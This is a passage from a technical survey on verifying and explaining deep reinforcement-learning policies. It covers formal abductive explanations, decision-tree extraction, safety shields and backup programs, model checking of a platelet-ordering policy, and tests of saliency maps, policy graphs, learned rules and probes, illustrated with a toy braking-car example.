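"The distance is 0.1" forces the car to brake in the smaller region, but this explanation doesn't show how much further away the obstacle could be with the car still forced to brake. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) presents Reinfier, a tool that repeats a query with different numbers until the answer changes, much as whiRL does for Aurora. The paper calls the value at which the answer changes a breakpoint.

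On the unit square with d = 0.1, a search can check whether the car ever goes instead of braking at a speed of at least 0.5. This query is UNSAT, but the same query with a threshold of 0.2 is SAT, and further queries narrow the breakpoint to 0.25. At this distance, then, the car brakes at any speed from 0.25 up, which is more informative than an explanation that fixes the speed at exactly 0.9. Marques-Silva notes that abductive explanations can also use ranges and other relations instead of exact values.

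Yang and colleagues use breakpoints to answer five kinds of questions: where the boundary between two decisions lies, which changed inputs would violate a property, how sensitive the output is to each feature, which features are important, and whether the policy behaves as intuition suggests. To measure sensitivity, Reinfier varies one feature by a small amount ε, holds the others fixed, and searches for the largest change in the output. For the car at d = 0.1 and v = 0.9, an error of 0.1 in either reading changes the gap between the two scores by up to 0.2, so the policy is equally sensitive to both.

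They also built these measurements into a training program, Reintrainer. After several rounds of training, it checks whether the policy satisfies the required properties. If one fails, it searches for a weaker version that the policy does satisfy and uses the difference to measure how far the policy is from satisfying the original. It then penalises violations in proportion to their size, giving more weight to features with a larger effect on the output, and resumes training.

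On six control tasks, every policy from Reintrainer satisfied its required property, while ordinary training achieved this on three. Reintrainer's average rewards were equal or slightly better, although on some tasks the differences were small compared with the variation between episodes. These results are evidence that sensitivity measurements can help a training program, but the experiments didn't test whether they help a person understand the policy. Because the search takes a lot of computation, the program measures the remaining gap for only one number per property. For properties that cover several steps, Reinfier cannot by itself handle random or unknown environments.

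### Larger networks and weaker guarantees

According to Marques-Silva, researchers first computed abductive explanations of neural networks in 2019 but have since made no observable progress with the original definition, which lets free features take any value. Most recent work limits how far those features can move from their current values.

The restriction makes queries easier but can make the explanation shorter than anyone would want. Take the braking car at d = 0.1 and v = 0.9 again, and let each free feature move by at most r:

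| Largest change r | Features needed to force braking |
|---|---|
| up to 0.325 | none |
| above 0.325, up to 0.65 | distance or speed |
| above 0.65 | distance and speed |

With a small r, the car brakes in every permitted state and the explanation is empty. The empty explanation correctly indicates that the decision is stable, but does not show why the car brakes.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses this restricted definition and saves time by explaining a smaller network first. The method merges units that behave alike and replaces each output with a range certain to contain the true value. If a set of features forces the decision in the small network, it also forces the decision in the original. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the method adds units back and tries again. The explanation shrinks as the network grows, and a user can stop once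 it is short enough. The experiments were on classifiers, not control policies.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to ten times on small classifiers. For image networks with hundreds of thousands of units, it uses a looser definition of an explanation, called "verifier-optimal". *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses a different kind of network, which passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results. A solver can therefore examine one feature at a time, and the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. A control policy built this way could not represent interactions between features, such as a rule that high speed matters only near an obstacle. According to both papers, their methods are still limited by what verification tools can handle.

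Explaining a policy with a small, discrete state space may not require a solver. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches outwards from the current state, running the policy as a black box. It reports the connected region of states in which the action stays the same and the smallest changes to the state that alter the action. If the braking car's distance and speed came in steps of 0.1, the region around d = 0.1 and v = 0.9 would contain 45 of the 121 possible states, and the nearest state in which the car goes would be seven steps away. Elashkin and Grumberg also repeated the search during training and saw these regions change from erratic to stable as the policies improved.

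Another option is to accept a set of features that makes the decision highly probable instead of certain. In the smaller braking region, the car brakes in 99.4% of the area even when no features are fixed, so at a threshold of 99% the explanation is empty.

Marques-Silva warns that adding a feature to a probabilistic explanation can invalidate it. Suppose the car brakes at d = 0.38 and v = 0.6. Fixing no features meets the threshold, but fixing only the distance lowers the share of braking states to 94%, which is below it. The greedy algorithm can therefore keep a feature it doesn't need. If it tries to free the speed first, the share drops to 94%, so it fixes the speed again. It then frees the distance and stops with "speed", even though the empty set would have passed.

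### How much these sets explain

A minimal abductive explanation proves that certain inputs were enough for a decision. Whether this counts as explaining the decision is less clear.

Several minimal explanations can be correct at once. In the smaller braking region, "because the obstacle was close" and "because the car was fast" are both proved, and the order in which the algorithm frees the features determines which one the engineer sees. In a similar example from Selvey and colleagues, Yvette has both cash and a pass, and either one explains why she drives straight to the toll gate. An investigator who sees only one explanation could wrongly conclude that the other feature played no part.

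Defenders reply that a minimal explanation is still good evidence of a fault. Each feature in it is needed given the others, so if "sunny" appears, the weather can change what the policy does. Selvey and colleagues compared two very different orders for removing features and found that the size of the explanation changed only moderately, except in Parking. A tool can also report which features are relevant and which are necessary. Marques-Silva calls a feature relevant if it appears in at least one minimal explanation and necessary if it appears in all of them. For the braking car, both features are relevant in the smaller region but neither is necessary, while on the unit square both are necessary. However, deciding whether a feature is relevant can be much harder than finding one explanation.

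Free features can also take combinations of values that never occur, since a solver can pair any distance with any speed, even if the car's other controls rule some pairs out. The explanation is still sufficient, but it may include features that aren't needed for the states the real system can reach. On the unit square, the explanation includes the speed partly because a very slow car would go at d = 0.1. If the engineer knows that the car never drives at less than 0.5 when the controller is active, adding v ≥ 0.5 to P removes those states, and the distance alone is enough.

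Selvey and colleagues call such facts background knowledge. For single decisions, adding them to each query keeps the result minimal. Their faster algorithm for sequences loses this guarantee, and they do not solve this problem. In the GridWorld and TurtleBot experiments, the transition relation partly serves the same purpose by excluding states that could not follow one another.

The explanations also leave out the policy's goals and its internal computation. "Speed" is a complete explanation of why the fast car brakes in the smaller region, but it does not include the obstacle or the collision that braking avoids. Because the definition depends only on which action the network picks for each input, two networks with the same behaviour have the same explanations, even if one estimates the risk of a crash and the other uses a stored table of actions.

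A safety check may not require an account of the network's reasoning. An engineer who wants to know whether the weather can affect a payment decision needs a reliable answer about inputs and actions. Marques-Silva argues that such reliability is essential when the stakes are high, but he also reports that researchers have found bugs in publicly available tools for logical explanations. The proof therefore depends on the correctness of both the explanation program and the solver.

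The 2023 experiments did not test how well people understand these explanations. Both teams instead measured the size of each explanation, assuming that shorter ones are easier to interpret. Bassan, Amir and colleagues suggest extending their method from input features to hidden units. That could identify which internal values force an action, but someone would still have to work out what those values represent.

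## Explanations from simpler policies and safety models

A solver has to analyze the whole policy network to prove that an explanation of a decision is correct, which limits the approach to small networks. Some researchers instead prove properties of something simpler, such as a decision tree that imitates the network or a filter that can override it. These are easier to verify and read, but a proof about them may not hold for the network itself.

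### Extracting a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action by applying a series of tests, such as whether the distance is at most 0.4. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which specifies an action. Every leaf covers a box of states with the same action, so a solver has no ReLUs to split.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, present VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a policy network:

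1. Run the network in its environment and record each state it visits and the action it takes there.
2. Draw a training sample from these records, favouring states in which a wrong action would be costly.
3. Train a decision tree on the sample.
4. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree visits.
5. Add these records to the others and return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

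Step 4 is necessary because the tree's mistakes take it to states that the network never visits. An earlier imitation algorithm, DAGGER, already did this. VIPER's addition is the weighting in step 2:

```
weight(s)  =  V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) for any action a
```

V(s) is the return the network can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. The weight is small for a car on an empty road, where one wrong action barely reduces the return, and large just before an obstacle.

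Counting how often the tree agrees with the network can be misleading. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy matches the best policy in all but one state and earns nothing, while another disagrees with it almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum. They also prove a limit on how much reward the weighted method can lose, but the proof requires a convex loss function. Decision trees don't have one, so the method is a heuristic for trees.

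| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three rewards are the maximum possible. The weighting also affects the size of the tree, since DAGGER, which doesn't use it, needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly. Unlike a three-node tree, one that large is too hard to read to be much of an explanation.

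### Proofs about the trees

In toy Pong, a ball bounces around a frictionless screen, and the player loses if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies from the new position, so the player never loses.

The SMT solver Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle moves back and forth and misses it. The original network did not have this fault, so the extraction had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues found that either of two repairs was enough. One added a question at the top of the tree to force a safer action in that situation, and the other lengthened the paddle from 8 to 9. Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the repaired player never loses. The proof assumes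 perfectly elastic bounces and a minimum vertical speed for the ball.

The cart-pole proof is weaker. It shows only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps when all four variables start within 0.05 of zero, and it uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion.

The team also tried to prove stability, meaning that the controller brings the pole to rest upright. Neither the network nor its tree was stable. Both had perfect rewards, but the reward only required the pole not to fall. The team had to extract a new tree from a classical controller instead of a network. They proved that this tree is stable when every state variable starts within 0.03 of zero, again using an approximation of the motion.

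The Atari Pong test had no model of the game, so it checked only how far a state can change before the tree picks a different action. This took under 3 seconds for each of five states. On a separately trained network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and ran out of time on the fifth after an hour. Network verifiers have become much faster since then, so the gap is probably smaller now. The Atari network takes images as input, while the tree takes the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, so a deployed tree would need software to extract these numbers, which the proof does not cover.

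### If the network is deployed instead of the tree

Suppose an engineer replaces the braking controller with a tree that has a single test: brake if d is at most 0.4, otherwise go. If the brakes stop the car within one step, a car that starts more than 0.4 from the obstacle never crashes under this tree. A step covers at most 0.2, so the car is still more than 0.2 from the obstacle when it first brakes, and it stops in time.

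For distances up to 0.4 and speeds of at least 0.5, the tree and the network agree on 99.4% of the region. But under the network, the slow car at v = 0.1 still hits the obstacle without braking. If the engineer deploys the network and keeps the tree as its explanation, the proof that the car never crashes applies only to the tree.

Deploying the tree avoids this problem but may lose some performance, as with the half-cheetah. A third option is to run both, with the network in control and the simpler policy ready to take over.

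### Programs that take over from the network

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, extract a short program for this purpose. Their main example is an inverted pendulum, which a controller has to keep upright by applying a force. The user supplies the form of the program, here a weighted sum of the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The method sets both weights to zero and then repeatedly tries small random changes, keeping the program close to the network's actions and heavily penalising unsafe states. It found:

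```
action  =  −12.05 · angle  −  5.87 · angular velocity
```

A verifier then looks for a barrier function that would prove the program safe. If it finds none, the method tries again with a smaller set of starting states. It keeps adding programs for the remaining states until the programs cover them all, and joins the programs with if-then rules.

During operation, the network proposes an action and the system uses a model to predict the next state. If that state lies inside the invariant (the set of states that the program is proved never to leave), the system takes the network's action. Otherwise it takes the program's action. The combined system is safe even though nobody has verified the network, provided the model predicts the next state correctly. Zhu and colleagues use known equations of motion with bounded disturbances, polynomial approximations and discrete time steps.

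With a limit of 90 degrees on the pendulum's angle, the program never had to intervene in simulation. The team then tightened the limits on angle and angular velocity to 30 and extracted a new program, without retraining the network. In 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, the network alone entered the unsafe region 41 times. The new program prevented all 41 violations and overrode only 414 of the 5 million decisions.

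The formula is easy to interpret as a rule that pushes the pendulum left when it is leaning and moving right. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it also gives an intuitive picture of how the network works. This is plausible near the states on which they matched the formula to the network, but the safety proof is not evidence that the two match, because it does not depend on the match.

### Staying safe during training

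The pendulum's network had finished training before it got its backup program. An agent that learns on a real robot also needs protection while it is still trying things out. Earlier methods fixed the set of safe actions before training, which could prevent the agent from discovering better ones. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, present REVEL, which updates the backup program as the agent learns. At every point in training, the policy has the form

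```
if every state that could follow f(s) is inside the invariant:   take action f(s)
otherwise:                                                      take action g(s)
```

where f is the network and g is a verified program made of linear rules for different parts of the state space. The engineers write the first version of g by hand. REVEL then repeats three steps:

- **Lift:** train a network to imitate the current program.
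- **Update:** improve the network by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the program ready to step in.
- **Project:** build a new program that imitates the improved policy as closely as possible and is still provably safe.

In REVEL, the safety of the whole policy depends only on the program and its invariant, so REVEL never has to verify a network. The guarantee covers every policy used in training, but it requires a worst-case model that includes everything the environment could do in response to an action.

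Frequent intervention slows learning, because the network learns nothing useful from actions it did not choose. Anderson and colleagues derive a bound on the expected performance loss that grows with the probability that the program takes over. The derivation assumes that the cost is convex in the policy. In experiments on ten control tasks, REVEL kept exploration safe in many cases where a standard constrained training method did not, and it found better policies than methods with a fixed backup.

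### How a shield decides what is too risky

The backup programs are one kind of shield. Another kind is a table that lists the allowed actions for each state and leaves the choice among them to the network. To build it, a model checker calculates the risk of each action:

```
risk(s, h)     =  lowest probability, under any policy, of a violation
                  within h steps from state s
risk(s, a, h)  =  sum over next states s′ of   P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1)
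```

The risk of an action is the chance of a violation if the agent takes that action now and the safest available actions from then on. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold ε set by the user.

Take the earlier example of the car at v = 0.5 whose brakes work 90% of the time. With a threshold of 5%, the shield looks like this:

| Distance | Risk of braking | Risk of going | Class of state | Allowed |
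|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1% | 1% | Safe | both |
| 0.3 | 1% | 10% | Critical | brake |
| 0.2 | 10% | 100% | Dangerous | brake |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | Dangerous | both |
| 0 | – | – | Unsafe | none |

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) divides states into four classes. In a safe state, every action is below the threshold, and in a critical state, only some are. In a dangerous state, every action is above the threshold, but no violation has happened yet. In an unsafe state, the violation has already happened.

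Blocking every action in a dangerous state would leave the agent with no action to take. Rieder and colleagues allow the action with the lowest risk, or all the tied actions if several share the lowest risk, as happens at d = 0.1. Other shields use a fixed fallback such as braking or landing.

The shield lets the car go at d = 0.4, although braking would be ten times safer. A threshold of 0.5% would block the car from going. The threshold applies to each decision separately, and the risk calculation assumes that the agent acts safely afterwards, so risks just below the threshold can add up over a run.

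### Explaining the shield

A shield may have hundreds of thousands of entries, and it blocks actions without explanation. Rieder and colleagues explain these decisions with trees at three levels.

The first tree sorts all states into the four classes. The second explains which actions the shield allows in one leaf of the first tree. The third starts with a blocked action and adds the most probable paths from it to a violation until their total probability reaches the threshold.

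In their example, a driver wants to know why a car at position 3 may not keep its speed when there is an object at position 7. The first tree shows that the state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows that only braking is allowed when the distance is less than 5 metres. The third shows that keeping the speed would take the car to position 5, where even braking would end in a collision.

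The team tested the method on three tasks. In one, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid with holes in it and slips in a random direction 5% of the time. At one position the shield blocked a move north, and the third tree listed paths into a hole with a total probability of 8%, above the 7.5% threshold. On random grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50, the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield's table. They were larger when holes covered 20% of the grid instead of 15%, because closely spaced holes make it harder to separate critical states from dangerous ones.

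The other two tasks had a threshold of zero. In one, a car on a highway must stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles, and in the other, an aircraft at an airport must taxi close to a centreline. The table gives the number of entries in each shield and the number of nodes in each tree. Second-level sizes are averages.

| Task | Shield | Single tree | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
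| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

A single tree achieves most of the compression. In three of the six cases, it has fewer nodes than the first- and second-level trees combined. The hierarchy is most useful in the largest case, where it replaces a tree of 555 nodes with two trees totaling about 100. The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for those two trees, just under 70 and 36.

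These sizes depend on which quantities the trees can test. The team supplied helpful ones, such as the distance to the nearest hole or the distance left before the car must react. For the largest highway task, they note that one more such quantity would shrink the first tree drastically, but finding it takes detailed knowledge of the task. They measured how understandable an explanation is by the size of its tree and left a user study to future work.

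The first two levels reproduce the shield's decisions exactly, so they have none of the approximation error of a tree that imitates a network. But the shield is only as accurate as its model of the world. In the largest highway task, agents crashed a few times during training even with the shield on, because the model did not quite match the simulator.

The trees also do not explain how the network chooses among the allowed actions. They can show why the car was not allowed to accelerate, but not why the network changed lanes when three actions were allowed.

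### Switching the shield on only where it is needed

Checking every decision takes time, and most of the checks change nothing. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use verification to find out where the shield can stay off:

1. The sampling tool ε-ProVe divides the input space into boxes that are probably safe and boxes that contain violations.
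2. Marabou checks each probably safe box. If it finds a counterexample, the box counts as unsafe.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe boxes into fewer, larger ones. This may include some safe states, which costs time but not safety.
4. An optional step rewrites the unsafe boxes as a compact logical formula.
5. The shield runs only when the current state is in an unsafe box.

The team trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and kept the best five for each. In the simpler task, Particle World, none of the five collided in 100 trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. In another test without a shield, their collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62%, low enough that 100 trials could show no collisions.

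The full shield prevented all collisions in Particle World and overrode only 5% to 11% of the actions, but it made the agents more than 30 times slower. The next table compares it with the guided version. Each slowdown is relative to running the network alone.

| Task | Slowdown, full shield | Time guided shield was on | Slowdown, guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 times | 29–45% | 13–22 times |
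| Robot navigation without a map | 4.4–4.8 times | 1–62% | 1.5–3.6 times |

Preparing each Particle World agent took about two hours on a computing cluster, nearly all of it spent on Marabou's proofs. The team skipped these proofs for the robot, so its guarantee is only probabilistic. They also left out the logical formula in both tests because it was slightly slower than the list of boxes.

This is the only shielding method here that proves anything about the original network. In the safe boxes, the proof covers the network's own actions, and elsewhere safety depends on the shield. Corsi and colleagues need a model of the environment to write the requirements, which must account for consequences far enough ahead. For example, a car at d = 0.3 and v = 1 can continue for one more step without crashing, but then it can't stop in time. If the requirement forbade only immediate collisions, a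 verifier would approve continuing, and the shield would stay off when it was needed.

### Model checking and explaining a policy for blood platelets

Probabilistic model checking can analyze the original network if the environment has a finite model with known probabilities. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the tool of the same name to a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets last about five days, so ordering too many wastes donations, while ordering too few endangers patients.

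The model uses demand figures from a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. Its state includes the day of the week, the amount of stock of each age and any pending order. The bank can hold up to 30 units, each representing four real platelet pools, and can order only on weekdays. Demand is random, with a different average for each day, and the penalty for running short is five times the penalty for letting stock expire. Gross trained a network with three layers of 256 neurons on this task.

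COOL-MC starts from the initial state, runs the network to get an action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats for each new state. The resulting Markov chain has 5,209 states, compared with about 1.7 million in the full model, because the network's actions never lead to the rest. The network's size has little effect on the method, since the tool only runs the network and never encodes it as constraints.

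The probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps was 2.9%, and the probability of completely filling the store was 1.1%. Each day takes two steps, one for ordering and one for demand, so 200 steps is 100 days. In about half of the stockouts, the stock had never dropped below five units beforehand, so staff would have had little warning. The probability of filling the store is only a rough sign of waste, because platelets can also expire in a half-empty store.

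Model checking of the full process gave an optimal stockout probability of about 3 in 10 billion, so the trained policy is far from the best possible in this model. As problems grow, checking the full process becomes impossible sooner than checking a single policy.

To explain the policy, Gross cut the network's connections to one input at a time and recalculated the probabilities. Cutting the input for the amount of the freshest stock raised the stockout probability by 1,048%, to about 33%. Cutting the input for the second-freshest raised it by 883%. The input for the oldest stock had the largest effect on the probability of filling the store. Cutting the input for the pending order changed neither probability, unsurprisingly, because in this model an order arrives before the next ordering decision.

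These percentages are exact, but each describes an altered network that always receives zero in place of the missing input. They measure how much the policy's safety depends on that input across the whole run, but they don't explain why the policy placed a particular order.

Gross also changed all of the policy's 14-unit orders, which it places in 11.8% of its reachable states, to 6 units. The stockout probability stayed at 2.9% and the chance of a full store at about 1%. Gross concludes that the policy places these orders when stock is already plentiful. Another possible explanation for the unchanged probabilities is that the policy rarely visits those states, which could account for a much smaller share of days than of reachable states.

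All these results assume that demand follows the model. For example, the model caps daily demand at 20 units, which affects estimates of very rare shortages.

### Language models and links between hidden units

The idea of replacing actions comes from *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, a 2024 paper by Gross and Helge Spieker. A language model explains what went wrong in unsafe behaviour found by the model checker and suggests a different action. The model checker then recalculates the risk with the new action.

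Only the recalculation is guaranteed to be correct. For the car with unreliable brakes at d = 0.4, a language model might suggest braking instead of going. The recalculated crash probability would be correct even if the language model's explanation named the wrong cause, such as the car's speed sensor.

Gross and Spieker have also combined model checking with co-activation graphs, which link hidden units that tend to be active at the same time. The model checker identifies states that matter for a safety property, and the graph shows which units tend to be active together in those states. Unlike a tree or a shield, this gives a view of the network's internal computation. But the links are correlations, and the safety result does not prove that the linked units cause the safe behaviour.

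## Explanations without proof, and how they are tested

Explanation methods that do not provide proofs can handle much larger networks, because they only need to run the policy or measure its internal values. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews over 250 papers and sorts the methods by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy. There is no agreed standard classification, and other surveys divide the field differently.

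### What each method shows

A saliency map shows which parts of an input most affected a decision. One common method blurs a small patch of a game screen, runs the network again and records how much its outputs change, then repeats this across the screen. Other methods compute how sensitive the outputs are to each pixel, or cover up whole objects. For the braking car at d = 0.1 and v = 0.9, the brake score exceeds the go score by 1.3. Replacing either reading with 0.5 cuts this margin to 0.5, so distance and speed are equally salient. The car still brakes in both cases because the brake score remains higher, but saliency measures only how far the scores move, not whether the action changes.

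A counterfactual state shows what would have to be different for the policy to act otherwise. For the same car, it could be a state with the same distance but a speed of 0.24, at which the car goes. A contrastive explanation would only name speed as the feature to change, while a counterfactual also gives the new value. For image inputs, some researchers train a second network to draw a realistic screen on which the agent picks another action. Counterfactual trajectories cover whole runs. The user proposes a different behaviour, and the method compares its likely consequences with those of the agent's policy. Saulières notes that counterfactual methods are still under-represented in reinforcement learning.

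Summaries help a viewer see how an agent behaves in the most important moments without watching hours of footage. HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by the gap between the expected returns of the best and worst actions, then shows short clips around the states with the largest gaps. This ranking is much like VIPER's weighting.

A policy graph summarizes the agent's strategy. The method records many runs and groups similar states into nodes, often using predicates such as "the pole is falling left". Arrows between nodes show which actions the agent took and how often each led to another node. This resembles the predicate abstraction that Vinzent and colleagues use for verification. Their solver checks every possible transition, but a policy graph contains only those that occurred in the recorded runs, so it may omit a rare failure.

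Rules learned from traces describe when the agent takes each action. A learning program searches for short if-then rules that reproduce the recorded pairs of states and actions. The user chooses the vocabulary, so the rules can contain only terms the user included.

The last group of methods examines what the network represents internally. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from the network's hidden values. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate features without being given a list of concepts. It rewrites the hidden values as a code in which almost every number is zero, and a researcher then works out what the few active features correspond to. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, compares these features with concepts such as which shape the agent selected.

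A feature can match a concept even if the agent does not use that feature. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes steering, a test of whether the agent uses it. Researchers hold the feature at a large value while the model runs and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Fidelity tests and user studies

A fidelity test checks whether an explanation predicts what the policy does, while a user study checks whether it helps people predict, trust or repair the policy. An explanation can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a printout of all the network's weights determines every action but would help almost nobody, while a simple account of the agent's strategy may be easy to follow and wrong.

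### Saliency claims under intervention

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps. They found 46 claims about agents that relied on these maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims went beyond describing what the agent was "focusing on" and proposed an explanation of its behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

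They then tested three such explanations on agents trained to play Atari games. They used a version of the games that let them move objects or change the score directly, so the altered screens were still valid. Blurring a patch of pixels, by contrast, can produce an image that the game would never show.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at a "tunnel" through the wall, and the map highlights the tunnel. If the agent had learned the general idea of a tunnel, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the bricks were moved sideways. Instead, the highlight grew weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

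The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways, such as fixing it or replacing it with random numbers, and ran 50 samples of each. Every change reduced the agent's reward but hardly affected the score's saliency. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one of the four was statistically significant. The agent did depend on the score, but the saliency map was almost no help in predicting how much each change would hurt it.

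The third explanation was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies. Across 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance had no consistent link to its saliency. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect either.

The maps may still have been right about the network. The Breakout network may have responded to those pixels, but only when the tunnel was in a particular place. The mistake was made by people, who inferred from the importance of those pixels that the agent aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers then need to test by other means. Their tests cover three hypotheses and one type of agent, so they show that such explanations can fail but not how often.

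### Running a policy graph as a controller

One way to test a policy graph is to let it control the system. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021) did this for the cart-pole task in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning*. They built each graph from 2,000 runs of a trained network. At every step, their controller found the node for the current state and took the action the network had chosen most often there.

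The first graphs used ten predicates from earlier work, which had judged its explanations by comparing them with sentences experts had written. The explanations could sound sensible, but the controller often dropped the pole or drove the cart off the track. The team concluded that the predicates could not describe a pole that leans to one side but stays stable because the cart is moving. They added two predicates for this case and repeated the test on 105 trained networks.

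| Controller | Runs that lasted all 200 steps |
|---|---|
| Network | 78.65% |
| Policy graph | 78.16% |
| Network or graph, chosen at random at each step | 72.95% |
| Network or random action, chosen at random at each step | 5.54% |
| Random actions | 0% |

The graph succeeded about as often as the network, but this does not mean that it made the same decisions. It failed noticeably more often between steps 25 and 50, which the team attributes to situations where the pole leans far over. The mixed controller provides stronger evidence that the graph's actions fit the network's strategy. If they had often conflicted with it, switching between the graph and the network should have caused many more failures, as switching between the network and random actions did.

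It is unclear why the two new predicates helped so much. As printed, they apply only when the pole is neither falling nor stabilising, which by the paper's definitions means that its angular velocity is exactly zero. That should almost never happen. The program may have used a looser definition than the paper gives.

### Rules learned from traces

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well learned rules match an agent's behaviour. Inductive logic programming looks for the shortest set of logical rules that fits the agent's recorded decisions.

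The main task is a simulated warehouse in which two robots fetch requested shelves and deliver them to a goal. The warehouse is an 11 × 10 grid with 32 shelves, two of which are requested at any time. Each robot sees only the cells within three steps of it. One learned rule is that a robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

The team's main measure of fidelity is the activation rate. For each action a, it is

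```
number of times the agent took action a and the rules also gave a
-----------------------------------------------------------------
            number of times the agent took action a
```

The activation rate for the full set of rules, averaged over ten training runs, rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. Even the final rate is low for an explanation of the whole policy, although it is hard to interpret as a share of decisions because the paper defines it as a sum over the actions. The rules for picking up and putting down shelves matched the agents' behaviour better than those for moving. A robot can often reach the same place in several ways, so its movements are harder to capture in a few rules.

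A high activation rate does not by itself show that the rules are accurate. For the braking car, the rule "always brake" has an activation rate of 100% for braking, because the formula counts only the moments when the car did brake. A full test would also have to count the moments when the rule predicts "brake" but the car goes.

The team also tested which parts of the rules mattered. When they randomly changed what a robot was carrying or where the requested shelves were, the activation rate fell sharply. Changing the other robot's position had the least effect. When they applied the rules to larger warehouses with up to 80 shelves, the rates generally fell, but the rules for picking up and putting down shelves still worked fairly well.

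In a second task, two agents try to keep an opponent away from a target. The agents' rules often gave different actions in the same situation. Veronese and colleagues suggest that each agent learned to guard a different place. Errors in the rules could also have contributed.

Even short rules are easy to misread. The paper describes one of the warehouse rules as making an empty robot pick up a requested shelf when the robot is one cell below it. But the printed rule requires a requested shelf at distance 0 to the east and 0 to the south, which probably means the robot is already in the shelf's cell. The team did no user testing, which might have shown how common such mistakes are, and leaves user-centred evaluation to future work.

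### Changing an agent's internal plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their version has four boxes on an 8 × 8 grid. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. This type of agent is not given an explicit model of the game, but it behaved as if it planned. For example, it solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute.

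The team guessed that the agent might store a plan square by square. They tested for two concepts:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square, if it ever does.

Both concepts depend on what the agent does later, so the team could only label the squares after each game ended. They trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest probes received only the 32 hidden values for one square and had 160 adjustable weights, too few to compute a plan on their own. Probes trained on the hidden values predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes trained on the visible board.

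The team drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, and these usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The team could watch the agent extend a path forwards from a box and backwards from a target, or drop a short route that turned out to be blocked.

The probes show only that the information is present, not that the agent uses it. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the hidden values that represented the plan. The agent could then form and carry out plans the researchers had chosen, which is direct evidence that the representation affects its behaviour. A minimal set of input features, as in the solver experiments, would not have shown the plan or its effect on behaviour. However, the detailed analysis covers one agent playing one game, and the researchers had to guess the right concepts in advance.

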